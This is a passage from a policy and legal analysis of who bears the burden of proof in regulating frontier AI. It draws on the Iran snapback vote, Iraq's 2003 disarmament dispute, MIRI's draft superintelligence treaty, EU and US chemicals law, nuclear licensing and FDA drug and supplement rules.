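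Sanctions normally need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback procedure, the Council voted instead on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Iran's supporters therefore needed the nine votes, and Britain, France or the United States could veto the relief.

Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was breaking the nuclear deal. On 19 September only four of the council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, but argued that the United States had broken the deal first by leaving in 2018. Iran's main problem was the procedure rather than the facts. The sanctions would return unless the council acted,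 so the accusers did not have to persuade the council that Iran's argument was wrong.

The rule decided the vote, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as legally invalid, so the dispute continued. An AI treaty could use the same design for chips, ending supplies to an accused country unless a council voted to continue them. That would prevent the country's allies from protecting it with a veto, but a hostile government that could both make the complaint and veto the renewal could cut off an innocent rival by itself.

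### Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer and kept poor records. It also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, so other governments had good reason to distrust its later denials.

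In November 2002 the council passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete account of its weapons programmes. It delivered about 12,000 pages, but UN inspectors found little new evidence in them. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the council in February 2003 that the burden was on Iraq to disarm and not on inspectors to find what it had hidden.

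Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, had described the gaps in January. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of this. In February, Blix warned the council not to conclude that the missing agent existed, although he could not rule it out. His inspectors had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. In March, he said that resolving the remaining questions would take months.

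The United States and its allies invaded that month. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. The team found a few old chemical munitions, and American troops later found several thousand more, all made before 1991. Iraqi scientists told investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it.

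Resolution 1441 required Iraq to account for its weapons, and Iraq failed to do so. Much of the case for war mistakenly treated this failure as proof that Iraq still had the weapons. The burden of proof made the mistake easier, because an innocent state that had lost its records could not clear itself. The burden was not the only cause, since the US government also claimed to have direct evidence, including reports of mobile weapons laboratories that turned out to be false.

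### Missing chips under MIRI's proposals

A state accused of hiding AI chips could be unable to account for all of them, as Iraq was with its weapons. Suppose sales records show that a country bought 1,020,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, but inspectors can count only 1,000,000. The missing 20,000 might be broken, resold or hidden. At half their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 28 hours. The gap is too large to ignore, even though it is only 2% of the total and might be a bookkeeping error.

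*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to prevent such gaps. The draft, which is closely related to the agreement by Scher and colleagues, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared facilities, and would update a register of them at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, and nobody could destroy chips without its oversight.

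These rules put the burden of proof on the owner but give the owner an easy way to meet it. Iraq would have had much less trouble in 2003 if inspectors had watched it destroy its weapons in 1991 and signed a certificate. The rules do not help with chips that someone threw away before the treaty began. A fair system would probably need to treat those missing chips as a reason for more inspections and not as a violation.

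The draft sets a different test at each stage of enforcement.

| Stage | Who must be satisfied | Of what | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring declared chips | The agency | "Sufficient assurance" that nobody is misusing them | The chips must be switched off |
| Challenge inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | No inspection |
| Dispute | A majority of the council | That a violation occurred; no standard of proof stated | No penalty from the council |
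| Protective action | The state that acts | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty | No authority to act |

At declared sites, the accused state bears the burden of proof. If the agency cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the chips are shut off, even without evidence of cheating. This rule is harsh on a hospital that depends on the chips, but its consequences are small and reversible compared with what happened to Iraq.

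For a suspected secret site, the accuser would have to persuade at least eight council members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Once the agency called an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could watch it and search vehicles that left. That should stop anyone from removing thousands of chips unnoticed, although someone inside could delete a model in seconds. The accused country would also have to approve the inspectors, which could cause delay if the agency had not agreed on a list beforehand. The draft limits such inspections to 20 a year in each country, so accusers could not follow up every weak tip.

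The version by Scher and colleagues is much more favorable to the two leading powers. Its council would start with only the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, and would need consensus for all "proactive" decisions. Read together, those clauses would let either country block an inspection of its own suspected sites. Each could still use satellites, spies and informants to monitor the other, but a challenge inspection is most useful when those methods raise a suspicion they cannot confirm.

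### Disputes and the use of force

The *Tentative Draft* would require an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the accuser could take it to the council. The accuser would then have to win a vote for the council to order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action.

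The International Court of Justice used a similar division in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania just because it controlled the area. But because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, and Britain won. An AI council could reason the same way about a sealed building with a huge electricity supply and a record of chip deliveries.

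Both MIRI proposals treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent, which would be difficult. This presumption has no exception for a state that can show another purpose, so a government that trained an oversized weather model without permission would be in the same legal position as one trying to build a superintelligence.

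That assumption matters most for protective actions, which in the *Tentative Draft* include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and should follow milder measures such as sanctions unless time is short. But the authorising clause lets a single state act on "credible evidence" without a council vote, even though a state would need seven other votes to inspect a suspicious building.

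The drafters' reason is speed, because a council might still be debating when a superintelligence was finished. The accused country could complain afterwards that another had misused the power, but it would then have to persuade a majority of the council. General international law is less favourable to the attacker. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States defended its destruction of Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf as self-defence, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the attacks on the ships. It found the evidence about the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and rejected the claim of self-defence. "Credible evidence" is probably a lower standard, so a strike that complied with the draft could rest on evidence the court would have found too weak.

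## How chemical, nuclear and drug law divide the burden

Governments have regulated chemicals, reactors and medicines for decades. Some of their laws put the burden of proof on different parties for different decisions, as a layered AI regime would. The history of these laws shows how companies and regulators act when the burden falls on them.

### Three routes in EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in June 2007. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2009), speaking for the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, told Congress that REACH makes companies responsible for showing that their chemicals do no harm. This is the general principle, but in practice the burden of proof depends on which of three routes a decision takes.

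| Route | Who must show what | How many | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company submits data on its substance | About 21,500 substances by the 2018 deadline | Usually three weeks for a completeness check |
| Authorisation | The applicant justifies each use of a listed substance | 59 listed substances by 2022 | Ten months for expert opinions, then a decision by the European Commission |
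| Restriction | Authorities show an unacceptable risk | More than 70 entries, most of them from earlier laws | About a year for expert opinions, then legislation |

A company must register with the European Chemicals Agency any substance it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and it must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The agency checks that the file is complete, but this check does not cover the quality of the data. If the company hears nothing within three weeks, it can normally start selling. Registration therefore imposes a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. Even so, German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the large-volume registrations they examined fell short of the requirements.

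Authorisation covers substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. Once a substance is listed and its cut-off date has passed, nobody may use it without permission. The applicant must show that it can adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

The EU's courts have enforced this burden. In 2016 the Commission let a company keep selling two lead-based pigments for paint, although Sweden argued that safer substitutes were available. The EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019, holding that the Commission must refuse permission if doubt about the alternatives remains after the authorities have examined the evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021.

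But applicants can benefit from delay even when they bear the burden of proof. In 2015 a group of companies asked to keep using chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. The Commission granted most of the request in December 2020, and in 2023 the Court of Justice annulled much of that decision. Companies could legally use the chemical throughout those eight years, partly because a timely application keeps a use legal until the Commission decides.

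Under the restriction route, authorities must show that a risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU. This is also slow. In 2017 the Commission asked the agency to look into microplastics added to products, and the restriction became law in September 2023. Even so, the Commission sometimes prefers this route. In 2023 it asked the agency to prepare a restriction to replace authorisation for chromium compounds, because it had received so many applications to use them. The burden would then return to the authorities, who would have to make one large case instead of judging hundreds of small ones.

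### Evidence before tests in the United States

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and their makers did not have to test them unless the agency issued a rule requiring it.

To issue such a rule, the EPA had to find that existing data were inadequate and testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts might reach people or the environment. Officials told Stephenson's office that each rule took two to ten years. By 2009 the EPA had required tests for only about 200 of the roughly 80,000 chemicals in use.

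New chemicals faced a little more scrutiny. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before production, and the EPA could limit or ban the chemical if the agency had too little information to judge the risk. But 85% of the notices contained no health or safety data, and Stephenson found that the EPA seldom used its power to demand more data. It usually estimated a new chemical's risk by comparing it with chemicals that had a similar structure.

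Companies had good reasons not to test. A test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The law also required companies to give the EPA any data suggesting that a product posed a substantial risk, and they could avoid producing such data by not testing.

By 2009 the EPA had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals under the act. One was a class called PCBs, which Congress had ordered the agency to phase out.

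### How the asbestos rule fell

Asbestos should have been an easy case for regulators because it was known to cause lung cancer. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, and its expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the agency ordered companies to phase out almost all asbestos products over seven years. It estimated that the rule would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

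Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down most of the asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, although Judge Smith (1991), writing for the court, agreed that asbestos was toxic. The EPA needed only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, but it lost mainly because of what it had to prove with that evidence.

The act told the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. It listed the options in order, from a total ban down to milder measures such as warning labels. Smith read this to mean that the EPA could ban a product only after showing that none of the lesser measures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The agency had compared a complete ban only with taking no further action, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had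 not worked out what stricter workplace rules would achieve, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. Smith answered that Congress had not required the EPA to eliminate all risk.

The EPA also had to consider what would replace asbestos. Brakes accounted for most of the lives the rule would save, and Smith praised the agency's work on them. But an engineering study commissioned by the EPA raised doubts about whether replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and the agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result. The likely substitutes for asbestos water pipes carried their own cancer risks.

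The court also objected to the rule's costs, which it examined product by product. The whole rule would have cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life, and the ban on shingles even more. The EPA replied that it had left out the lives saved after 2000, but Smith did not accept that benefits the agency had chosen not to count could outweigh costs that large.

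The rule let companies apply for a waiver if no good substitute appeared, and the EPA argued that this made the ban less burdensome. Smith disagreed, reasoning that the EPA could not lighten its own burden of proof by making companies persuade it to grant waivers, which they would not need without the ban.

The surviving part of the rule banned asbestos products that nobody was making when the EPA issued it in July 1989, and uses that nobody had yet invented. Smith accepted that the agency could not calculate the costs and benefits of unknown products, and thought the waiver sufficiently protected anyone who later wanted to make one.

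The burden of proof explains only part of the case. Rothschild (2024), a history of the rule in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, also covers political delays and interference by the White House budget office. But the EPA did not complete another ban or restriction under the same part of the act for at least 17 years after the ruling.

### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress amended the act in June 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement. According to the EPA's *Highlights of Key Provisions…*, the amendment also barred the agency from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA must still consider costs when it chooses how to address the risk. It can now order tests without first writing a rule. Once it finds an unreasonable risk, it has two years to issue a final rule, or four with an extension.

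Before the reform, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now the EPA has to make a finding on the chemical's safety before the company can sell it. The company still doesn't have to prove the chemical is safe, since the agency makes the finding, but a lack of evidence no longer leads to automatic approval.

The reform made the EPA more active. In 2024 it issued final rules on asbestos and four solvents, as many chemicals as it had restricted in the act's first 33 years. But nine and a half years after the reform, no court had ruled on a restriction made under it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*.

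The first ruling came in September 2026, when the appeals court that had rejected the asbestos rule struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review…* that the EPA's 2020 evaluation had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of 53 uses. The agency later replaced these separate findings with a single one for the whole chemical, and its rule banned 40 uses and set strict conditions for the other 13.

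*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court required the EPA to show an unreasonable risk for each use, and allowed it to restrict a use only as far as necessary to remove that risk. The court also found too little evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wore no protective equipment. All the bans and exposure limits in the methylene chloride rule lapsed, even though the court did not find the solvent safe. Congress had removed the act's requirement that the EPA rule out less burdensome restrictions first, but a regulator that wanted a broad ban still had to justify it for each use.

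The case also shows that a regulator's willingness to meet its burden can change with an election. The EPA issued the rule under President Biden, but in May 2025, under President Trump, it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). A company that has the burden has a reason to keep arguing because its own interests are at stake.

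Even the EPA's new power to order tests has limits. The D.C. Circuit (2024), another federal appeals court, ruled for an industry group that had challenged a test order, because the EPA could not rely on evidence it had kept out of the public record.

A statute can also make a regulator justify doing too little. For certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, the 2016 reform requires the EPA to reduce exposure as far as practicable, without first evaluating the risk. In May 2026 a third appeals court reviewed an EPA rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant. The EPA had declined to regulate exposure through recycling, disposal, wastewater and sewage sludge, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court found no substantial evidence for those decisions and sent the rule back to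 the agency, but left its existing restrictions in force.

### Licences and orders for nuclear reactors

In US nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* (10 CFR 2.325) places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A company that wants to run a reactor therefore has to persuade the NRC, while NRC staff who want to shut down a licensed reactor have to prove their case.

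Grandey (1974), in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof*, complained that after almost a century of administrative law, agencies and courts had not settled how much members of the public must prove when they oppose a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given these opponents a limited burden of production. They must raise a specific objection and support it with facts or expert opinion. The applicant must then persuade the hearing board that the objection is wrong.

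An applicant can lose at a very late stage. In January 1984, after Commonwealth Edison had spent billions of dollars on its Byron plant in Illinois, a board refused to let the company operate it. The board had no confidence in the quality of some contractors' work, though it had not found the plant unsafe. The company brought more evidence from a large programme of reinspections, and the board approved the plant that October.

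The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an enforcement order take effect immediately if it has adequate evidence, which is a lower standard than it must meet later at a full hearing. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It did not have to show that an accident was likely. The reactors stayed shut for about two years while the company changed its management and retrained its staff.

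Regulators can also require more proof from themselves than the law does. In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar parts, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency seemed to be waiting for absolute proof of danger, although the law let it act if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety.

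Officials may hesitate to shut down a reactor even when the written standard is easy to meet, because a shutdown costs the owner a great deal of money and the officials can expect criticism if they find nothing wrong. An AI tripwire could face the same problem.

### Why a drug maker must prove more than a supplement maker

US drug approval, Tegmark's model for lifting a ban on superintelligence, took its present form in two steps. The first came in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened.

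That default nearly let thalidomide onto the US market. A company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor but could not show that the drug was harmful. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

From 1938 to 1962, drug companies had the burden of proving that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and they could sell it if the FDA did not object. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's active approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The FDA then applied the effectiveness requirement to drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

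Dietary supplements, such as vitamins and herbal pills, follow nearly the opposite rule. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell most of them without showing the FDA any evidence of safety, though it must notify the agency 75 days before selling a supplement with certain new ingredients. The FDA can remove a supplement as "adulterated" if it presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. In court, the government must prove every element, and the judge does not defer to the agency's view of the evidence.

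The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004. It withdrew most of the proposed limits in 2000 after government auditors criticised the evidence. Companies did not have to report injuries at the time. In 2002 the largest seller handed over more than 13,000 customer complaints, and in February 2003 a professional baseball player who had been taking ephedra died of heatstroke.

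A company challenged the ban, and in 2005 a federal judge ruled that the government had not proved that doses of 10 milligrams a day or less were dangerous. This was hard to prove because testing a suspected poison on volunteers would have been unethical. An appeals court restored the full ban in 2006. It accepted that even a small risk could be unreasonable if the product had no real benefit, which gave the government a standard it could meet.

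### How companies choose the lighter burden

The same substance can be a drug or a supplement. In the 1990s Pharmanex sold Cholestin, a supplement made from red yeast rice that contained lovastatin, the active ingredient of a prescription drug for high cholesterol. Pharmanex did not need the years of trials that the drug's maker had needed to get approval. The FDA said Cholestin was an unapproved drug, but a trial judge disagreed, and the agency did not finally win until 2001.

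Whether a product is a supplement or a drug often depends on its label. A supplement's label may say that the product helps maintain healthy cholesterol levels, but if it claims to treat high cholesterol, the product is legally a drug. A company can therefore avoid the heavier burden by making a weaker claim about the same pill. The FDA estimates that the number of supplements on sale grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to more than 50,000 in 2019. Many of these products would never have been drugs under any law, so the growth does not show how many companies were avoiding drug approval.

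Some companies choose the heavier burden of proof because it pays. A company can market an approved drug as a treatment for a disease, insurers may cover it, and the law protects it from some competition for several years. If a regime offers nothing comparable, companies will probably choose the lighter category whenever they can.

Chemical companies can switch to unrestricted substances too. When the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts from January 2020, some paper makers moved to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that scientists suspected of similar effects on hormones. The authorities had proved their case only against bisphenol A, so they would have to prove a new one to restrict bisphenol S.

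AI developers would have even more room to do this. A company might describe a general model as a coding assistant, stop training just below a compute threshold, or release a model's most worrying ability as a separate piece of software. Testers cannot establish what a model is for as reliably as a chemist can identify lovastatin in a pill, whatever the label calls it.

### What carries over to AI

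An AI regulator that needed evidence of danger before it could demand tests would have almost the same problem as regulators under the 1976 chemicals law, because it would depend on companies that had a reason not to collect that evidence. REACH avoids this by requiring data first, but its registration files show that companies may submit poor data if nobody checks.

The asbestos case matters most for the tripwire. If a regulator tried to halt a training run, the developer could argue that tighter security or closer monitoring would be enough. If the law required the mildest adequate measure, the regulator would have to show that neither would be enough, possibly while the run continued. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to defend, since the part of the asbestos rule that survived covered products nobody was making. But the EPA had evidence from existing products that asbestos harmed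 people's lungs, and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

The use-by-use approach of the methylene chloride ruling would work badly for AI. The EPA could list 53 uses of a solvent and measure exposure in each, but users of a general-purpose model find new uses every day, and the same ability can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A regulator that had to prove an unreasonable risk for each use would never finish.

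The biggest difference is that regulators under these older regimes can learn from limited harm, such as a few volunteers falling ill in a drug trial. Even when people die, enough others survive to change the rules. The EPA had decades of records on sick asbestos workers. The world's roughly 440 power reactors together accumulate 10,000 reactor-years in about 23 years, so their record can at least cast doubt on a claim that meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

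AI systems in the licensing tier could provide this kind of experience. Millions of people use them, most of their failures are small, and a company can withdraw a bad model from its own servers. Waiting for complaints before acting, as regulators do under supplement law, might be tolerable for the weakest of these systems, but it would make no sense for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

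Even for weaker systems, experience may accumulate too slowly. The asbestos rule took ten years to write, and a court rejected it two years later. If a regulator had begun a similar process when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it would publish its rule in late 2032, probably years after companies had stopped using the models it covered.

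## Gaps and contradictions between the tiers, and how to repair them

A chemical or a drug usually stays under the same rules for years, but an AI system could be licensed, halted and then banned within months. Each change could shift the burden of proof, so a layered regime needs rules for moving a system between tiers as well as rules for each tier.

### When two rules really conflict

A regime can set different burdens of proof without being inconsistent. In 1995 a California jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 another jury held him liable for the same killings in a lawsuit by the victims' families. The verdicts are compatible because prosecutors had to prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the families only had to show that he was more likely than not responsible.

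Two rules contradict each other only if they give one system opposite results at the same time, for example by licensing a company to run a model and ordering the company to destroy it. To avoid this, a law has to put each system in one tier at a time and state which rule prevails when two seem to apply. For example, a ban could override a licence, and a halt could override a licence until the halt ends.

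The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues settles part of this order. It presumes that oversized training is aimed at superintelligence unless the treaty's technical body has authorised the training, so an approved medical model would be exempt from the presumption. The draft is less clear about a small, approved run that goes wrong. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids countries to develop it "by any means", so a country could break the treaty through a run that American and Chinese inspectors had approved in writing.

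The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act may have a similar flaw. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but according to Reason, nobody could legally possess a system that still had one of the listed traits. Without an exception for supervised removal, a company would be breaking the law until the removal was complete.

### Rules that work alone but fail together

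A regulator can also create a gap by combining sound rules. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* considers a regulator that can test a company's service only from the outside. The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers licences whose value depends on the test results. It wants every compliant company to expect a profit, and every non-compliant company to expect a loss and so stay out.

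The paper proves that the regulator can achieve this if and only if the set of non-compliant services is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant.

Suppose the law lets a chatbot give harmful answers to at most 5% of chemistry questions and at most 5% of hacking questions. Model A gives harmful answers to 8% of the chemistry questions and none of the hacking questions, and Model B does the reverse, so both are illegal. A company that sends each question to A or B with equal probability averages 4% on both subjects and passes. This would not work if the law covered only chemistry, because a mixture of two models that both exceed 5% also exceeds 5%.

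The regulator could refuse a licence to any service whose results might come from such a mixture, but it would then also refuse a single model that scored 4% on both subjects. It could instead require the two rates to add up to less than 8%. Model A, Model B and the mixture would all fail, but a model that gave harmful answers to 7% of chemistry questions could now pass. An inspector with access to the company's computers would avoid the problem by seeing that there were two models.

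### Systems that nobody can prove safe or dangerous

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber 1983) compares agencies that license new products with agencies that set standards for old ones. Licensing admits only products that are "acceptably safe", while standard-setting excludes only those that are "unacceptably hazardous", and many products are neither. In the earlier test example, every probability of danger fell into this gap, so the outcome depended on the AI system's tier.

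One of Huber's examples is benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In the late 1970s the US workplace safety agency cut the legal limit for benzene in the air from ten parts per million to one. It was also moving towards making employers prove that any exposure to a carcinogen was safe. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown a significant risk. Huber pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration could have refused a new food additive simply because nobody had proved it safe.

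One remedy is to use the same risk limit in every tier and change only who has the burden of proof. The risk thresholds that *Affirmative safety* would require developers to meet could also be used for a tripwire. With a limit of 1%, the regulator in the test example would allow a system that passed and stop one that was flagged, whoever had the burden.

The burden of proof would still matter if the risk estimate were uncertain and the standard of proof were high, just as it does when a system's tier is uncertain. A common risk limit therefore closes most of the gap only if the standard of proof is moderate.

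It is also hard to find one limit that suits every system. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 100 people amounts to one expected death. For a system that could kill all eight billion people, a limit of one expected death would cap the risk at about one in eight billion. Nobody knows how to show that complex software is that safe, so the limit would amount to a permanent ban on such systems. Lawmakers could set different limits for different harms, but they would have to justify each one.

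Regulators would also have to measure risk in a way that companies mostly do not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers usually use capability thresholds to decide what risk is acceptable. These thresholds are proxies for risk that don't state how likely or severe the harm is. To apply a single limit, a regulator would have to turn a finding such as "can help a chemist make a toxin" into a probability of harm, and experts would probably disagree about the number.

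### Why a developer might not look for danger

A tripwire gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because finding one may end the project. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about employees who describe design risks in emails. It also cites a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank to show that internal documents can help plaintiffs win in court. Chemical companies had a similar reason to avoid tests under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

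*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) warns that a duty to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger, which would lead to a halt costing $100 million. The developer's expected cost of testing is $11 million, but skipping the test costs nothing if the law requires only that developers disclose results. A duty to test fixes this if the penalty is large enough. If the regulator catches half the companies that skip the test, the fine must exceed $22 million to make testing cheaper.

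Casper and colleagues explain why lawmakers can impose such duties before anyone has proved a danger. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. Process rules produce evidence, so weak evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner, even if it can be a good reason to postpone a ban. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety.

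Industry might object that documents collected this way will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That seems right as a matter of democratic principle, but the possibility of stricter laws will still give companies a reason to test less.

Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety frameworks, found that one company's framework had a trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). A later version dropped the trigger, and the paper found no explanation from the company.

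A company can also comply with a duty to test by running an easy test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) would have developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, because developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". For instance, a developer might have to defend its assumption that its testers worked as hard as real attackers would. A regulator could check that assumption more easily than it could prove the model dangerous.

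If the law counts missing evidence against the developer, it also has to allow for accidents. In US federal courts, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. That limit protects a company whose server failed, but intent is hard to prove. AI regulators could use a milder rule that does not depend on intent. If a required result were missing, the run would stop until the developer repeated the test on a saved copy of the model, which is usually possible.

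### Licences as a defence

Suppose a regulator licenses a model in March, and in June researchers discover that it can help design a virus. The developer may argue that it did only what the licence allowed.

In American law on medical products, the strength of this defence depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery during surgery, because federal officials had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician keep damages for the loss of her forearm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Federal officials had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not passed a similar bar for drugs.

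A licence can matter in criminal cases too. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police had told civil rights protesters that they could demonstrate across the street from a courthouse, and the state then prosecuted their leader for demonstrating near it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A developer that had relied on a licence could make a similar argument, and it seems fair not to send anyone to prison for something officials had told them was legal, but that is no reason to let the model keep running.

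The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a gap in its article on testing finished models. The article provides for test results to inform changes to the treaty's thresholds and research limits, but does not mention withdrawing permission from the tested model.

A better licence might lapse when specified new evidence appears. *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers state their assumptions, and these could serve as the conditions. Suppose a developer had assumed that no prompt could raise its model's score on a virology test above 40%. If someone found a prompt that raised it to 60%, the licence would end without a long argument about whether the model was dangerous. This is an extrapolation from the paper, and a regulator would need to try it on low-risk systems first.

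Another option is to suspend the licence the same way a training run is suspended. The burden of proof would then move to the developer once tests support the suspicion. The 30 days in the table are only an example.

| Stage | Who must show something | What they must show | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in force | The regulator | Reasonable suspicion of a danger | The model keeps running |
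| First 30 days of suspension | The regulator | Test results that support the suspicion | The licence resumes |
| After supporting results | The developer | That it has removed the danger or made it safe | The suspension continues |

Both remedies make licences less valuable. Suppose a company expects to spend $150 million on a model and earn $200 million from it. If the company sees a 30% chance of losing the licence before earning anything, its expected revenue falls to $140 million, and it will not build the model even if the model is safe. Competitors could also submit weak tips to get a rival suspended. The government could compensate companies for suspensions that prove groundless, but the expense might make a regulator slow to act on a real danger.

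Neither remedy works once people have downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive pre-release testing and an outside audit for open models more capable than the best closed ones. The developer of such a model arguably has to meet the full burden of proof before release, because any change to it afterward would come too late.

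### Fifty approvals with a 1% chance of error

A regulator can make a reasonable decision every time and still be likely to make a serious mistake eventually. Suppose each of 50 approvals has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Otherwise, it could range from 1%, if one shared flaw caused all the mistakes, to 50%, if no two mistakes ever happened together. However the errors are related, the regulator would wrongly clear an average of 0.5 systems over the 50 approvals.

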